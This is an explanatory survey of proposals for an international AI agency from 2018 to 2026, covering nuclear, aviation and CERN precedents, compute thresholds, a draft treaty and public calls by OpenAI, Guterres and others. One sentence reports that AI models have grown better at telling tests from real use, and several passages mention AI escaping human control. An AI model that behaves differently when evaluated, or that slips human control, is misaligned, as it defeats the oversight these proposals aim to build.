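# Proposals for an International Frontier AI Agency, 2018 to 2026

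## What an international AI agency would be, and what kinds of document propose one

An international AI agency is a proposed standing organisation, with its own staff and a mandate from states, that would oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scholars, companies, campaigners and officials have published designs for such a body since 2018. The designs differ in most details, but all would give a body above the level of a single state the job of checking these systems, which nobody has so far. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the United Nations (UN) Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

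The usual case for international action starts with how easily AI crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use a model far from where it was built, and that accidents and misuse can do damage even further away. A state with strict rules is therefore still exposed to models from states without them. Governments may also avoid regulating for fear of falling behind rivals, and an agreement that also bound those rivals could ease that fear. Ho and colleagues also expect that common rules would spare developers from conflicting ones, and that poorer countries might gain access to systems they cannot build.

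In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, the policy analyst Ryan Nabil argues that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and unequal access to technology are problems of arms control, human rights and development respectively, and that existing UN bodies would handle each of them better than a single agency for everything. Limiting the agency's mandate to the most advanced models answers part of this objection. It doesn't address Nabil's other point, that the great powers broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful but have no comparable agreement about the long-term dangers of AI.

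### Frontier AI, compute and FLOP

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where general-purpose models are those that can perform many kinds of task. The term has no agreed legal definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes three definitions in current use. The first is based on how a model compares with the best existing ones, and companies used it in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The second is based on whether a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The third, used by governments that want a numerical definition, is based on the amount of computing used to train the model.

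An agency would need a clear threshold for when its powers begin. A threshold set relative to the best existing models shifts with every release. One based on dangerous capabilities cannot be applied until there is a model to test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that test results before release do not reliably predict risk in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The main attraction of a threshold based on the computing power used for training is that developers can estimate it before training starts.

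"Compute" is shorthand for the chips, software and data centres behind AI. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years at full speed.

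Those two figures are limits in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspection of any cluster larger than sixteen such chips. A cluster just below the inspection limit would thus need two years to break the ban. Companies' biggest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a hundred times the proposed limit, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A hundred thousand H100s at full speed would finish a run of that size in about twelve days, though chips run slower in practice.

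A compute threshold, meaning a number of FLOP or chips above which rules apply, is easy to state but soon becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in four years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes how, since January 2025, improvement has come increasingly from further training after the first large run and from extra computing while a model is in use. A rule can count the further training, as the draft treaty does, but a limit on training does not cover computing during use.

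Some designs concern AI beyond the current frontier, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Some documents use these terms differently. The draft treaty, for instance, defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

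### Agencies, treaties, panels and summits

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. It may create an agency, give work to an existing one, or involve no agency. States set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and more than a decade later the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave it the task of checking the treaty's members. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI has no such existing agency, so the draft treaty has to create one.

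A scientific panel assesses evidence and has no power over anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is part of a series that states commissioned at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It contains no policy recommendations. The UN now has its own scientific panel, whose preliminary report is dated 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

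A summit is a meeting at which delegates may sign a declaration or commission a report, as they did at Bletchley, but no staff remain afterwards with a duty to check anything.

### The three bodies most often copied

The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, gives the agency two jobs, to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to make sure that the agency's help serves no military purpose. The second job depends on safeguards, which Madden, in *Viewpoint*, defines as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Safeguards cover the agency's own projects and anything else that states agree to place under them. Where they apply, inspectors have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. If inspectors find a breach, the Board of Governors calls on the state to correct it and reports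 it to the UN Security Council. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member. The agency has 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

This model has two limits that matter for AI. First, the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept safeguards only by voluntary offer, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities there. These states include the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers. Second, inspection requires physical access. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and by June it had resumed only at the Bushehr power plant. It could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kg of highly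 enriched uranium, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency of 193 states, writes standards for air safety and audits how well governments apply them. Its auditors question governments rather than inspecting airlines or airports. They ask each state a fixed set of questions about its laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, and the state's score is the share of satisfactory answers. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 states this way. When auditors find that a government is letting operators fly below the minimum standards, they tell every other member, and each decides for itself what to do. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft because national rules always take precedence over its standards, according to Impactpool's *ICAO*.

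CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory that several states own together. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires members to pay according to national income and gives each one vote in the governing council. It also bars the organisation from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. CERN has no authority over physicists elsewhere. A joint laboratory for AI could easily copy the funding and voting rules, but open publication would be harder to copy if the results were dangerous. If the purpose were to stop rival projects, the founders would need powers that CERN has never had.

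### Four kinds of document

Scholarly designs explain how an agency might work. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues developed jurisdictional certification, under which an international body certifies a state's regulation of AI instead of individual firms. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an AGI consortium, a single laboratory under several states that would develop the most advanced AI for all of them. Papers like these are the best place to find mechanisms and their weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of political support. Some of their authors also work for companies that an agency would oversee. Ho and colleagues, for example, include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

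Public calls are speeches, open letters and articles by prominent people. They show who wanted an agency and when, but usually don't specify what kind. In 2023, as Nabil observes, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had something like CERN in mind, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted something like the IAEA, a body that has little in common with CERN. The nuclear comparison returned in September 2026. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such appeal. A day later, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argued that governments should deal with AI as they had dealt with earlier global risks.

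A draft treaty must settle details that a speech can leave vague, such as who votes, how long a review may take and what numerical threshold triggers it. That precision is useful even to readers who reject the treaty's aim, because it shows the drawbacks. Such a draft is still not negotiated law. The drafters at If Anyone Builds It say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and call their thresholds guesses.

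Texts that governments adopted are the only direct evidence of what states would accept. Most of those on AI are soft law (non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards), including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Hard law is binding and precise, and a third party interprets it. Disputes over the IAEA's Statute, for example, can go to the International Court of Justice. A signature on a declaration shows that a government agreed to the wording at the time, but it is weak evidence of whether that government would let inspectors into a data centre. Some texts from government meetings contain promises by companies rather than governments, such as the Seoul commitments and the agreement, mainly on self-regulation, that executives signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026.

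### Five questions for every design

A reader can compare these varied documents by asking the same five questions about each. The first is whether the agency would govern states, as ICAO does, or companies, laboratories and owners of chips. The second is what its mandate would be, meaning its tasks and powers. Ho and colleagues list eight possible functions, including safety research, widening access to AI, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

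The trigger is the fact that brings a project under the agency's powers. It may be a finding that a model is dangerous, or a quantity such as the compute used in training. The draft treaty, for example, would require a state to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP within its jurisdiction before the run starts. Enforcement covers verification, which is how states check that others keep an agreement, and the consequences of a breach.

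Proposals differ on what a state would gain by joining. The IAEA could offer nuclear materials and technical help in return for inspection. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to jointly developed AI systems might serve the same purpose. The draft treaty relies more on exclusion, since states outside it could not own large numbers of AI chips.

The main documents and events run as follows, with the scientific reports included because later proposals draw on them.

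| Date | Document or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose an International Artificial Intelligence Organization | Scholarly design |
| May 2023 | Altman and colleagues at OpenAI call for a body like the IAEA | Public call |
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues set out four institutional models | Scholarly design |
| August 2023 | Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification | Scholarly design |
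| October 2023 | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an AGI consortium | Scholarly design |
| November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration | Adopted text |
| May 2024 | Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Company pledge at a summit |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | Adopted text |
| January 2025 | Experts publish the first International AI Safety Report | Scientific report |
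| 2025 | If Anyone Builds It publishes a draft treaty with its own agency | Draft treaty |
| February 2026 | Experts publish the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Scientific report |
| July 2026 | The UN's scientific panel publishes its preliminary report | Scientific report |
| September 2026 | Robinson and Üzümcü urge governments to govern AI like earlier global risks | Public call |
| September 2026 | Executives sign an agreement with President Trump, mainly on self-regulation | Company pledge to a government |
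| November 2026 | Guterres asks states for a framework with independent oversight by 2027 | Public call |

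## Scholarly proposals before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

Scholars first proposed designs for an international AI body years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They were concerned with self-driving cars, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and job losses, and saw machines as capable as humans as one more concern, further in the future. They mostly agreed that separate national rules would not be enough, but disagreed about how much power states would give a new body, and how soon.

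### An organisation that would start informally

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in which governments, companies and academics would discuss AI policy and draft common standards. They raised the problem of conflicting national rules and pointed out that withdrawing a policy already in place may damage a government politically. They therefore wanted coordination to begin before national policies diverged.

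Erdélyi and Goldsmith then asked how formal the organisation should be. A formal international organisation, such as the UN or the World Trade Organization (WTO), is based on a treaty and has a defined membership and a permanent staff. An informal one is based on a shared understanding among its members and needs little staff. One example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national authorities agree on standards for banks. Erdélyi and Goldsmith took six trade-offs from earlier research on why states choose hard or soft law and applied each to AI.

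No country could escape the changes AI would bring, so most would probably want to cooperate in earnest, which favoured binding commitments. Breaches would also be hard to detect, which is a common reason for states to prefer binding commitments to looser ones. But nobody in 2018 could list all the problems an agreement would have to solve, and the parties were likely to disagree about the ones they could name. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore concluded that states needed flexible arrangements while they learned.

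The case for a strong body was strongest on delegation, the extent to which states let a central organisation decide for them. Military AI and some kinds of data mining touch national security, where governments are most reluctant to give up control. But AI could also shift the balance of power between countries, which gives each of them a motive to cheat, and one country's policy affects its neighbours. For these reasons, the authors judged that an organisation with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be the better regulator. In the long run, they wrote, "powerful collective oversight and enforcement mechanisms will probably be indispensable". They still recommended starting with a weaker organisation, because they saw no chance of agreement on such powers until states had settled its purpose, its membership and what it would regulate.

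A similar conflict arose over control of information. Governments are wary of sharing what they know about technologies that could decide their future, and an informal body lets them withhold it. If they later signed a treaty on some uses of AI, they would have to disclose more so that others could check their compliance.

Effort, administrative needs and uncertainty more clearly favoured an informal organisation. A formal one takes a long time to negotiate and saves effort only once its standard procedures are running, whereas Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a quick response to applications already on the market. A large administration would have little to do while members were still deciding on their agenda. Formal bodies are also good at handling routine problems, which AI did not yet present.

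The organisation would therefore begin with soft law, and might adopt binding rules later if its members wished. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cited the precedent of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a loose arrangement of 1947 that grew into the WTO. That change took until 1995. At the same pace, an AI organisation founded in 2018 would acquire its stronger powers in the 2060s. Trade talks also slowed as more countries joined. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite figures showing that 19 countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986.

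In May 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) published a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They kept the six trade-offs and the passage on oversight and enforcement almost unchanged, but no longer insisted on a new organisation. When they wrote the first version, they found almost no discussion of institutional design. Two years later several bodies were active, and they thought it counterproductive to create another if an existing one could take on the role.

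They considered four candidates. The OECD had opened an AI Policy Observatory in February 2020 and had a long record of setting standards, but it would have to find a way to represent non-member countries. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had a global membership and had begun to draft standards on AI ethics. A roundtable in Dubai offered a venue away from the Western countries that usually lead such talks. Canada and France were setting up a Global Partnership on AI, but its structure and mandate were still too unclear to judge.

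The revised version also recommended a neutral host country and described a formal agency with regulatory powers as "rather remote at the moment", though it might one day be the best option. By then, Erdélyi and Goldsmith had noticed enthusiasm fading at some of the existing venues, where groups without clear objectives had produced little that anyone could implement. Their own plan risks the same problem, since an informal organisation has few fixed tasks and few staff to keep its members working.

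### Coordinators, panels and a research organisation

At the 2018 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Wallach and Marchant proposed an even looser arrangement than the one Erdélyi and Goldsmith presented there. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), they argued that AI was developing faster than legislatures and courts could act, and that no single institution could govern all of it. Governments, companies and professional bodies were already producing rules and principles but lacked a coordinator, a role Wallach and Marchant compared to that of an orchestra conductor.

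Wallach and Marchant first suggested a governance coordinating committee in 2015, for the United States. In 2018 they proposed an international one, with national and regional committees alongside it. It would collect information on every significant attempt to govern AI, look for gaps and overlaps, warn of new problems and bring the interested parties together. It would have no authority over them. Wallach and Marchant expected institutions to stay away from a coordinator that tried to take over their work.

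Their most developed idea was a way to give soft law some force without a regulator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their public promises, for deceiving consumers. If the committee drew up a code of practice and companies signed it, the commission could hold them to it. Courts could treat accepted standards as the measure of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Insurers could require compliance for coverage, funders for grants, and journals for publication.

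These methods would work best on companies that want customers, insurance or a good reputation in countries with strong courts. A company could not be held to a code it had never signed, and military laboratories do not need insurance or journal publication. Wallach and Marchant also left open who would pay for the committee, who would hire its staff and whether governments would take part. As a first step, they proposed a Global Congress in a fairly neutral country to draft guidelines on when organisations may use algorithms that nobody can fully explain.

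Nicolas Miailhe, of the think tank The Future Society, argued later in 2018 for an intergovernmental panel on AI. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments and leaves the decisions to them.

The most complete plan of these years combined a panel with a coordinator and a laboratory. In 2019 Kemp, Cihon and colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford sent advice to a panel on digital cooperation, which the UN Secretary-General had set up in 2018 with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as chairs. *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* recommended a regime under the UN, which might be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization or a body reporting to the General Assembly.

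Kemp and colleagues proposed a coordinator to connect the AI rules that existing organisations were writing for ships, road traffic, data and crime, and to promote treaties on neglected subjects. They modelled this role on the UN Environment Programme, which had helped bring about the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and faster reports on urgent matters. A government-funded UN AI Research Organisation would build AI for public purposes such as the UN's development goals. As a secondary task, it could do basic research on improving AI in a careful setting. Kemp and colleagues hoped it would draw talented researchers into cooperative work, but they gave it no power to restrain other laboratories.

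Kemp and colleagues took as their model for voting the International Labour Organization (ILO), where representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments. An AI body could also give votes to groups other than states. They did not specify which groups or how many votes. The choice would be harder than at the ILO, where employers and workers are recognisable parties to a labour dispute, because almost everyone has some stake in AI.

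Three of the group were more doubtful a year later. Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI needed a central institution at all, and used the ILO as a warning because it had struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. A central body can prevent treaties from working against each other, as happened when the agreement to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of substitute gases that warm the climate. It also spares poorer countries and campaign groups the expense of attending meetings all over the world. But it is slow to set up, and an ineffective one may block a better arrangement.

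Cihon and colleagues also saw a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. The leading AI powers were probably the states most averse to global rules, so an agency with strict rules might have few members, and one with many members might have weak rules. Separate agreements on different parts of the subject could help, because a powerful state could join some without accepting the rest. Cihon and colleagues did not choose between a central body and a scattered system. They warned that locking in a badly designed agency would be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and advised watching whether the existing organisations were filling the gaps between them.

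### An agency with red lines

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, had less patience with modest beginnings. He accepted that they reflected the difficulty of finding common ground, but objected that proposals like Erdélyi and Goldsmith's had neither binding force nor worldwide reach. His alternative was an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, which he also set out in *New Institutions* (2021), a chapter of his book *We, the Robots?*

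Chesterman's proposed agency would be stronger than the earlier bodies but narrower in scope. He thought comprehensive global regulation of AI was unrealistic and probably undesirable. Industry could write most technical standards, and national governments could enforce most laws, with an independent official in each country to look for gaps. The agency would deal only with red lines, meaning activities that no state should allow because they violate basic norms or seriously threaten other countries.

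To persuade states to join, Chesterman borrowed the IAEA's exchange of technology for restraint, which had let the nuclear powers keep their military advantage for the time being. In an extract from the book that Cosmos published, he explained that countries such as the United States and China would share some of their AI technology. In exchange, states would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons and to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence.

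Chesterman expected autonomous weapons to spread, just as the nuclear powers knew in the 1950s that other countries would learn to build the bomb. The leading states might therefore accept a general ban, because they may prefer it to a world in which everyone has these weapons. He pointed out that states had already given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons on the understanding that their opponents would do so too.

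Technology sharing is the weaker half of Chesterman's proposed bargain. He did not specify which technology the leading states would hand over, or on what terms. He also acknowledged limits to the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy depends on particular, unevenly distributed materials, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but he expected AI weapons to be neither. The IAEA can ask for equipment back, but asking a state to return a trained model would achieve little because the state could keep a copy.

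Chesterman proposed three red lines:

- States would not develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control".
- They would not develop AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping human control or containment.
- They would prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

The second is less strict than it sounds. Chesterman saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI, and thought the most realistic outcome was an agreement on the principle of human control. States would then periodically review progress towards general AI and reconsider whether research needed limits. For the third, he rejected a register of all AI systems because it might have to include almost every computer program. He suggested that AI systems could instead identify themselves, or carry a digital signature that it would be illegal to remove.

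The agency would write standards on human control and transparency, and collect and share information about systems that had gone wrong. The IAEA has kept a comparable database on nuclear material outside regulatory control since 1995. Chesterman also wanted states to report AI emergencies to the agency, which would help coordinate the response. He did not expect them to volunteer the information, particularly if they might escape blame, and cited the Soviet government's initial silence about the Chernobyl accident in 1986. States adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents only after that disaster.

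Chesterman drew on the IAEA's division of labour for the agency's organs. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all its members, meets once a year. Its Board of Governors, a smaller group of states, meets five times a year, appoints the IAEA's head and judges whether members are complying. He credited this arrangement with making the IAEA more effective than most international organisations. The AI agency would add ways for industry, academics and activists to take part, but its authority would come from states. It could not punish anyone itself, but in an extreme case the UN Security Council might act, as it has with the IAEA's help over North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

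That leaves the agency dependent on the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto action against itself. They include the United States and China, whose consent the bargain needs most. Chesterman recognised that both were especially wary of outside constraint, and that accommodating powerful states without discrediting the agency was among the hardest parts of the design. He also doubted that states would agree soon. They had created the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in recent memory, and AI had produced nothing comparable. He wrote that if no agency existed before the first true AI emergency, states would have to build one in a hurry to prevent the second.

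### Broad mandates and few triggers

All of these designs except Chesterman's would give one institution a very wide range of problems to handle. Wallach and Marchant listed antitrust, criminal justice, human enhancement, unemployment and threats to human survival. Kemp and colleagues' list ran from algorithmic bias and online propaganda to high-level machine intelligence, a concept close to AGI that they defined as AI that performs as well as an average person on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. They wanted one regime for both present and long-term problems because early decisions on present problems would shape what was possible later, though they thought the long-term effects could be far larger.

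Such a broad mandate makes it hard to decide when an agency should step in. A biased model does harm when an employer or a court uses it, and a weapon does harm when an army deploys it, but an uncontrollable system might be dangerous before it leaves the laboratory. No single fact about a project would reveal all three risks. Most of the designs do not specify what would trigger intervention.

A precursor, Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2017), would have required every AI laboratory and company to register its facilities, staff and research aims with a new UN body. Developers of any new method that surpassed human intelligence, even in a narrow field, would have had to report it to the body before telling anyone else. They could publish only after several independent teams had weighed the benefits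 and risks. A tax on companies whose AI replaced workers would have funded the system, although Chidambaram admitted that it was hard to distinguish replacing a worker from assisting one.

The reporting rule shows why a trigger defined in words is hard to apply. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so a rule that included narrow abilities would cover many harmless programs. A rule for general intelligence would need an agreed test, which Chidambaram did not provide. The reporting rule would also apply only once the system existed, too late to prevent the dangers it was meant to address.

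Cihon and colleagues came closer to later designs. They mentioned governing large-scale computing resources as one way to narrow an agency's mandate, noting that the supply of computing power was highly concentrated and that rules on it would affect almost every use of AI. But they did not develop the idea or suggest a numerical threshold. Compute thresholds became central only in later proposals, above all the draft treaties.

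Verification received even less attention. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warned that breaches would be hard to detect but proposed no way to detect them. Chidambaram proposed that laboratories be open to inquiries if required, but conceded that anyone can copy and alter source code quickly and that registration might not stop criminals. Chesterman wanted experts to trace rogue systems to those responsible, a task he called challenging and perhaps impossible. The lack of triggers made verification harder. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the result against a state's records, but they would have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is under "meaningful human control".

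### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments were meanwhile working on a more limited body. On 7 June 2018, before that year's summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that Canada and France would seek to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. In December, the Canadian Prime Minister's office published the panel's mandate, which was to write reports at its members' request, share information and identify gaps in other organisations' work, with no power to regulate or inspect.

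A draft plan in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the panel a secretariat and a steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society. The committee would meet two or three times a year. Participating countries would only have to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Kemp and colleagues had welcomed the initiative but wanted it, if it succeeded, to become truly intergovernmental and to take up subjects such as weapons.

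The United States vetoed the panel at the G7 in 2019, according to Cihon and colleagues. White House officials feared that it would harm American technology companies, although its recommendations would not be binding and it could not regulate companies, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). The plan went ahead under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. The United States joined in May 2020 to limit China's influence over AI.

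Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2020. Its four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). None was devoted to weapons or to the control of highly capable systems. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, would support projects by the groups' experts, who in the short term would also study how AI could help against COVID-19.

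The partnership had staff and a mandate of sorts, but no power to check anyone's AI. It was also incomplete as a forum, since its founding statement appealed to "shared democratic values" and neither China nor Russia was among the founders. Chesterman thought the emphasis on human rights and the link with the OECD suggested a wish to exclude China, and that the result might split the world into two approaches to AI.

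The partnership's history supports part of the case for an informal start. It launched two years after it was announced, which is fast for an international body. The United States had at first refused a panel that could only write reports, so it is unlikely to have accepted a stronger body. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith had wanted an informal body so that states with very different interests could find common ground. The partnership's members already agreed on much, and the United States had joined out of a wish to counter China, which made it harder to admit China later.

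## Public calls for an agency by companies, scientists and the UN Secretary-General

None of the Global Partnership's working groups dealt with controlling highly capable AI. In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, people with much larger audiences than the early scholars began calling for an international body to do this. Their calls brought the idea to governments and the public, but most were short and left out much of what a treaty would have to settle.

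### A neutral agency for present-day harms

In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* (The Economist, 18 April 2023), Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for the immediate creation of an International Agency for AI. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who founded a machine-learning company, and Reuel was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. They wanted the agency to be global, neutral and non-profit, with "guidance and buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, non-profit groups, academics and society at large.

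Marcus and Reuel's main complaint was a lack of coordination. Lawmakers around the world had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year, and Italy had banned ChatGPT. Marcus and Reuel feared a patchwork of rules that would leave loopholes and force companies to build a different model for each jurisdiction. They also saw some agreement to build on. In a poll of 13,000 people in 11 countries by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 91 per cent agreed that AI needs careful management, though this does not show that they wanted an international body to manage it.

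Marcus and Reuel gave three examples of the agency's work. It would develop policy and auditing tools for "off-label" uses of AI, such as an employer asking ChatGPT to judge a job candidate's file, where nobody could ensure that the answer was free of bias. It would consider how to penalise the mass spread of misinformation, and build tools to measure how much there was and how much of it came from AI. Its experts would also give quick advice on new developments such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that let amateurs link several AI systems to pursue a goal.

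A research institute with a policy staff could do all of this without entering a laboratory or stopping a project. Marcus and Reuel mentioned two precedents, the IAEA, which has rights of inspection, and ICAO, which takes a softer approach. They did not choose between them and wrote that finding the right model would take time, but that choice determines whether the agency could compel anyone to do anything. It is also unclear whether they meant an organisation of states, since a non-profit body with corporate support could exist without a treaty.

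### OpenAI's threshold

A month later, on 22 May 2023, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they expected the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence.

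This authority would have power over any effort above a threshold, measured by capability or by resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. OpenAI did not suggest a figure for the threshold or choose between the two measures.

OpenAI proposed an authority over "any effort" above the threshold. Taken literally, that goes well beyond the IAEA's powers, which depend on each state's consent. It would presumably cover projects run by the American and Chinese governments, and Altman and his co-authors did not explain why either government would consent.

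Altman and his colleagues were clearer about what the agency should not regulate. They proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the systems then in use posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would apparently have had no power over the products OpenAI was selling in 2023, and the exemption would have placed no burden on the company in the short run. There is a good argument for such an exemption, because an agency that had to license every chatbot would have little time for the most dangerous projects.

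OpenAI also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Marcus and Reuel proposed almost the opposite mandate, in which the agency would work on bias and misinformation in existing products. OpenAI would have left those problems to ordinary regulation. Both proposals cited the IAEA, so a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought they were the same.

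In the post, Altman and his colleagues also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and described two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the current efforts, or everyone could agree to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capability, with the new organisation backing the limit. The second option would require an agreed measure of capability, which OpenAI did not propose.

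As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the requirements that an agency might later impose, and individual countries could then put them into law. OpenAI set no date for either step and did not discuss which states would belong to the agency, how they would vote, who would pay, or what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection. It acknowledged that it did not yet know how to design the public oversight it thought necessary.

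Altman and his co-authors argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because that would require something like a global surveillance regime. The agency they proposed would face a milder form of the same problem, since it would have to find large projects whose owners did not report them. They answered that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". Much of the later scholarly and treaty work examines how effective such tracking could be.

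### Guterres, from an agency to a framework

Guterres first supported the idea at a press briefing on 12 June 2023, which he had called to discuss misinformation online. A reporter asked whether the UN should convene governments on AI, and Guterres replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy [sic] is today" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). When asked to expand on this, he said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

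Guterres liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had "some regulatory functions", "even if limited". He put expertise ahead of enforcement, whereas OpenAI had stressed inspections and limits on deployment. In the same briefing, he doubted that fixed rules could keep up with digital technology. He thought states could make binding law on a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, but most other norms would need constant revision through soft law.

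Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) presented Guterres's remarks as support for a proposal by AI executives. He had been less definite, saying that people had discussed such an agency in various places and that he would see it positively. When another reporter brought up OpenAI's proposal, he observed that developers were among the first to say regulation was needed, but added that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". Reuters also listed Sunak among supporters of an agency like the IAEA, although Nabil thought Sunak had something closer to CERN in mind.

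On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres (2023) welcomed "calls from some Member States for the creation of a new United Nations entity" in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He now mentioned three very different models: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Naming all three probably made the idea easier for governments to welcome, but it postponed the question of how much power the new body would have.

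Guterres said the body would help countries gain from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also lend expertise to governments that lacked it and support research on AI for development. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

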